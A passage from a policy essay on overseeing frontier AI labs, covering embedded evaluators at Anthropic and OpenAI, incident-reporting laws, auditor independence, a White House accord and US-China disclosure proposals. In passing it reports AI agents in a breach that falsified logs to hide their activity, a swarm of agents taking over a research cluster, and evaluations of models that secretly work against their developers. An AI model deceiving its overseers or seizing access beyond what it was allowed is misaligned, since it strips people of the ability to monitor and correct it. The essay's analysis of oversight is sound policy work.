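| Whistleblowing | A regulator hears what an employee knows | Nobody, though a law can forbid retaliation | Employees stay silent |
| White House accord | Outside auditors examine the companies that signed | Nobody | A company does the minimum or ignores it |

### Evaluators inside the companies

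When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has so far done more to keep its promise.

Anthropic's first choice of inspector was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

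In October, Anthropic also admitted six researchers from METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

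METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Refusing permission even occasionally can mislead readers. Suppose a quarter of all reviews find a serious problem, and a company blocks 60 per cent of those and, for ordinary commercial reasons, 10 per cent of the rest. Only 13 per cent of the published reviews will report a serious problem, compared with two-thirds of the blocked ones. Requiring the company to announce every review, including those it blocked, would therefore give readers useful information without revealing any methods.

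Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Examiners also don't always prevent bank failures. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them. METR has less power than those supervisors because it can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

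OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower than Anthropic's:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.
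- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and may not tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi approves of all four choices but says the access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they may talk only to some of the staff, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety policies. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach.

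A company can limit what evaluators publish without having a veto, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI show. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, an engineer might mention that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo cannot see the relevant logs, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

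Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the breach, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, the researchers' former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

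### Reports that the law requires

Companies can end these arrangements when they like, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Commission can demand access to a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act's requirements are less clear when a company uses a model only internally.

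California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or one day if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the usual deadline at 72 hours and gives oversight to the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a similar law.

In California, a loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The attack might still qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive the developer to evade the developer's controls. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. But the clause also requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could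 dispute. An agent that broke into a foreign government's server without deceiving its developer would probably not qualify. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company that can raise tens of billions.

Congress has considered broader duties. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes two bills introduced in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a company to report an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. The second bill could give officials some warning before anything went wrong, because a capability is enough to trigger a report.

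No deadline helps until the company notices the problem, which took OpenAI about eight weeks in the case of the Medicare breach.

### Audits, whistleblowers and the accord

Officials who receive a company's report also need a way to check it. Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models and audit their developers, UA.News reports. The closest thing so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then published a public one that included confidential details only with the company's approval. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release schedules, so that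 outsiders could learn about a model before its release.

Auditors may be too lenient if they depend on the companies they audit for work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

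AI companies could pay auditors through a common fund too. Random assignment would be harder, since few organisations can assess a frontier model, and rechecking would require a second team with the same access. Safety is also harder to verify than the chimney smoke measured in the experiment. A second inspector can repeat a smoke reading, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities.

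Whistleblowers can report what a company conceals from its auditors. California forbids frontier developers to punish employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to a manager who can act on it. The rule does not mention embedded evaluators or journalists. In 80,000 Hours, Wiblin sees signs that veto-proof majorities in both houses of Congress might support federal whistleblower protection. But the people who knew about He Jiankui's experiment told nobody in authority, even though most of them had little to fear. Employees therefore also need to know whom to tell and what is serious enough to report.

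Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House accord of 29 September, which covers more companies than the promises about embedded evaluators. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil the accord, which thezvi finds plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the accord while giving outsiders much less access than Altman promised.

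### Declaring training runs without limiting them

Two governments could also disclose their work to each other. An article in War on the Rocks examines a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size before it starts. Either country could train a model of any size, provided it declared the run and allowed monitoring. Laboratories and cloud providers would have to keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip counts and ask to visit a site if the figures did not match.

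The agreement would protect each country from surprise, but a country that expects to be ahead gains less from it. Suppose a warning benefits the laggard, which avoids an emergency effort to catch up after a shock, by *W*, and harms the leader, whose rival responds sooner, by *L*. A country that puts its chance of being ahead at *p* expects to gain (1 − *p*)*W* − *pL* by signing. If both countries think the chances are even, both expect to gain whenever *W* is greater than *L*. If both think one of them has an 80 per cent chance of being ahead, that country expects to gain only if *W* is more than four times *L*.

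*L* depends on how long a lead lasts. If the laggard will catch up within months, the leader gives up little by warning it. But if being first brings lasting dominance, the leader could lose everything it hoped to win by giving a warning. An American official who believes that the winner in AI wins everything, and that the United States is ahead, has a strong reason to refuse. The official might still sign if they feared that China would attack American data centres because of a rumour.

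Declarations also reveal more than intended. According to War on the Rocks, a series of declarations could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures could show how reliable a country's chips are. Combined with data on electricity use, hiring and publications, this information might help a rival predict when the next model will be ready. Better AI would make monitoring more accurate, but it would also let governments extract more secrets from the same records, including old ones they had stored. The article therefore proposes that the inspected country be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but says it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

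### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI at a high level since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Americans arrived at talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, says China naturally suspects that any American proposal for limits is a trap. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

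China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to the United States that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

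The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, which in the United States would probably mean a law like the FRONTIER Act. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

The channel was still unfinished by early November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries were establishing it and expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military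 SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. According to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when an interviewer asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions.

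Washington had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips only three days before the meeting, so even this much agreement is notable. But neither country would learn from it how far the other has got. The incident channel would be used to report accidents after they happened, whereas reciprocal warning requires a declaration before training begins. A working channel could still be a useful start, because Triolo expects its survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and a system for declaring training runs would face the same problem.

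### Slowing down only past a threshold

Fist, Khan and their colleagues, who work with the American think tank the Institute for Progress, are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They want the government to build the means of slowing it before deciding whether to use them. Officials would learn more about how AI companies automate their research, improve the government's technical expertise and pay for better verification tools. They would also define a threshold at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed it, the government would use incentives to shift its resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

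Fist and colleagues would require companies by law to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, what incidents occur and what values they train their models to follow. They would leave it to the companies to publish more about the science of AI and how far automation has gone, because they think leading developers in both countries already understand most of the technical trends. If they are right, secrecy about these trends keeps officials and the public uninformed more than it holds back a rival.

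A slowdown triggered by a threshold could come too late. Suppose AI research is going three times as fast as before when a company crosses the threshold, and the government needs six months to confirm the crossing, choose a response and enforce it. By then, the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in 18 months. The threshold would therefore have to be set at least that far below the dangerous level, and nobody knows where that level is. If officials allowed a wide margin for error, they might have to start slowing AI down immediately.

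Wiblin wants to do that anyway, and warns in 80,000 Hours that companies may be able to fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause that "can't wait until 2027". But Wiblin doubts Congress can overcome Trump's veto until another incident shocks the public, and he wants people to draft good laws before that happens. He and the Institute for Progress therefore recommend some of the same work for the coming months, though they disagree about whether to slow down in the meantime.

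Other critics worry about how a government would use the power to slow companies down. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Fist and colleagues share a narrower version of this concern, and reject any new regulatory system likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A threshold published in advance would limit officials' discretion more than a general power to block models they consider too dangerous. Officials would still have some discretion, because someone has to judge how much of a company's research is automated, and an official who wanted to favour one company could interpret the evidence generously.

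The government could also misjudge the harm of waiting. Fist and colleagues fear that if AI causes serious disruption before officials have prepared, the backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. This is a good argument for preparing early, but not for delaying a well-designed slowdown.

### Governments that race on what they learn

Officials might use confidential reports to speed up AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reports would go to the Department of Commerce, which also restricts China's access to chips. If they showed that an American company was close to automating its research, the department might see a chance for the United States to get further ahead. The Institute for Progress combines its transparency proposals with measures to extend the American lead, partly to gain time for managing risks and partly to strengthen the American position in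 negotiations.

China would know that Washington was receiving these reports, but not what was in them. An evaluator who reported only to one government could therefore help it control its own companies, but would not reassure its rival. Even if both governments had domestic disclosure, each could still be guessing about the other's companies, which would do little to calm a race between them. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint depends on competitors seeing each other's progress.

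Without such reports, however, the American government may know less than China. Wiblin suspects that model parameters have been stolen, and he thinks the theft may, in a sense, give China more extensive access to American models than Washington has. If he is right, most of what the American government learned from the reports would be things China could already find out.

Inspectors can also be spied on. If each outside organisation had a 5 per cent chance of letting a spy in each year, the chance of at least one leak a year from four of them would be 19 per cent. Keeping evaluators away from model architecture, as Anthropic does with METR, limits what a spy could get, but it also limits what METR can investigate. Any measure that restricts evaluators to the company's own offices and computers limits their investigations too.

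### What the public can still learn

Even when confidential disclosure is well run, the public has to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on internal tests and a survey of how the company's staff used its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR had seen some of this evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The reports California receives are exempt from its public records law, and the state plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries.

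Some of this secrecy protects people, since a full account of how an agent broke into a server could help criminals do the same. But that reason doesn't apply to the number of incidents, the date a company began using a model internally, or the fact that an evaluator asked for access and did not get it. Companies could publish these facts without helping anyone copy their models, though competitors would learn something about their progress.

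The public can also learn a lot if elected representatives question companies in public. Wiblin suggests that Congress make staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google testify under oath about which models their companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether any safety tests went so badly that the company never published them. He would also ask for a full account of an incident in which a swarm of AI agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI. Congressional committees can already summon witnesses without the president's approval, and they could hear the most sensitive answers in closed session.
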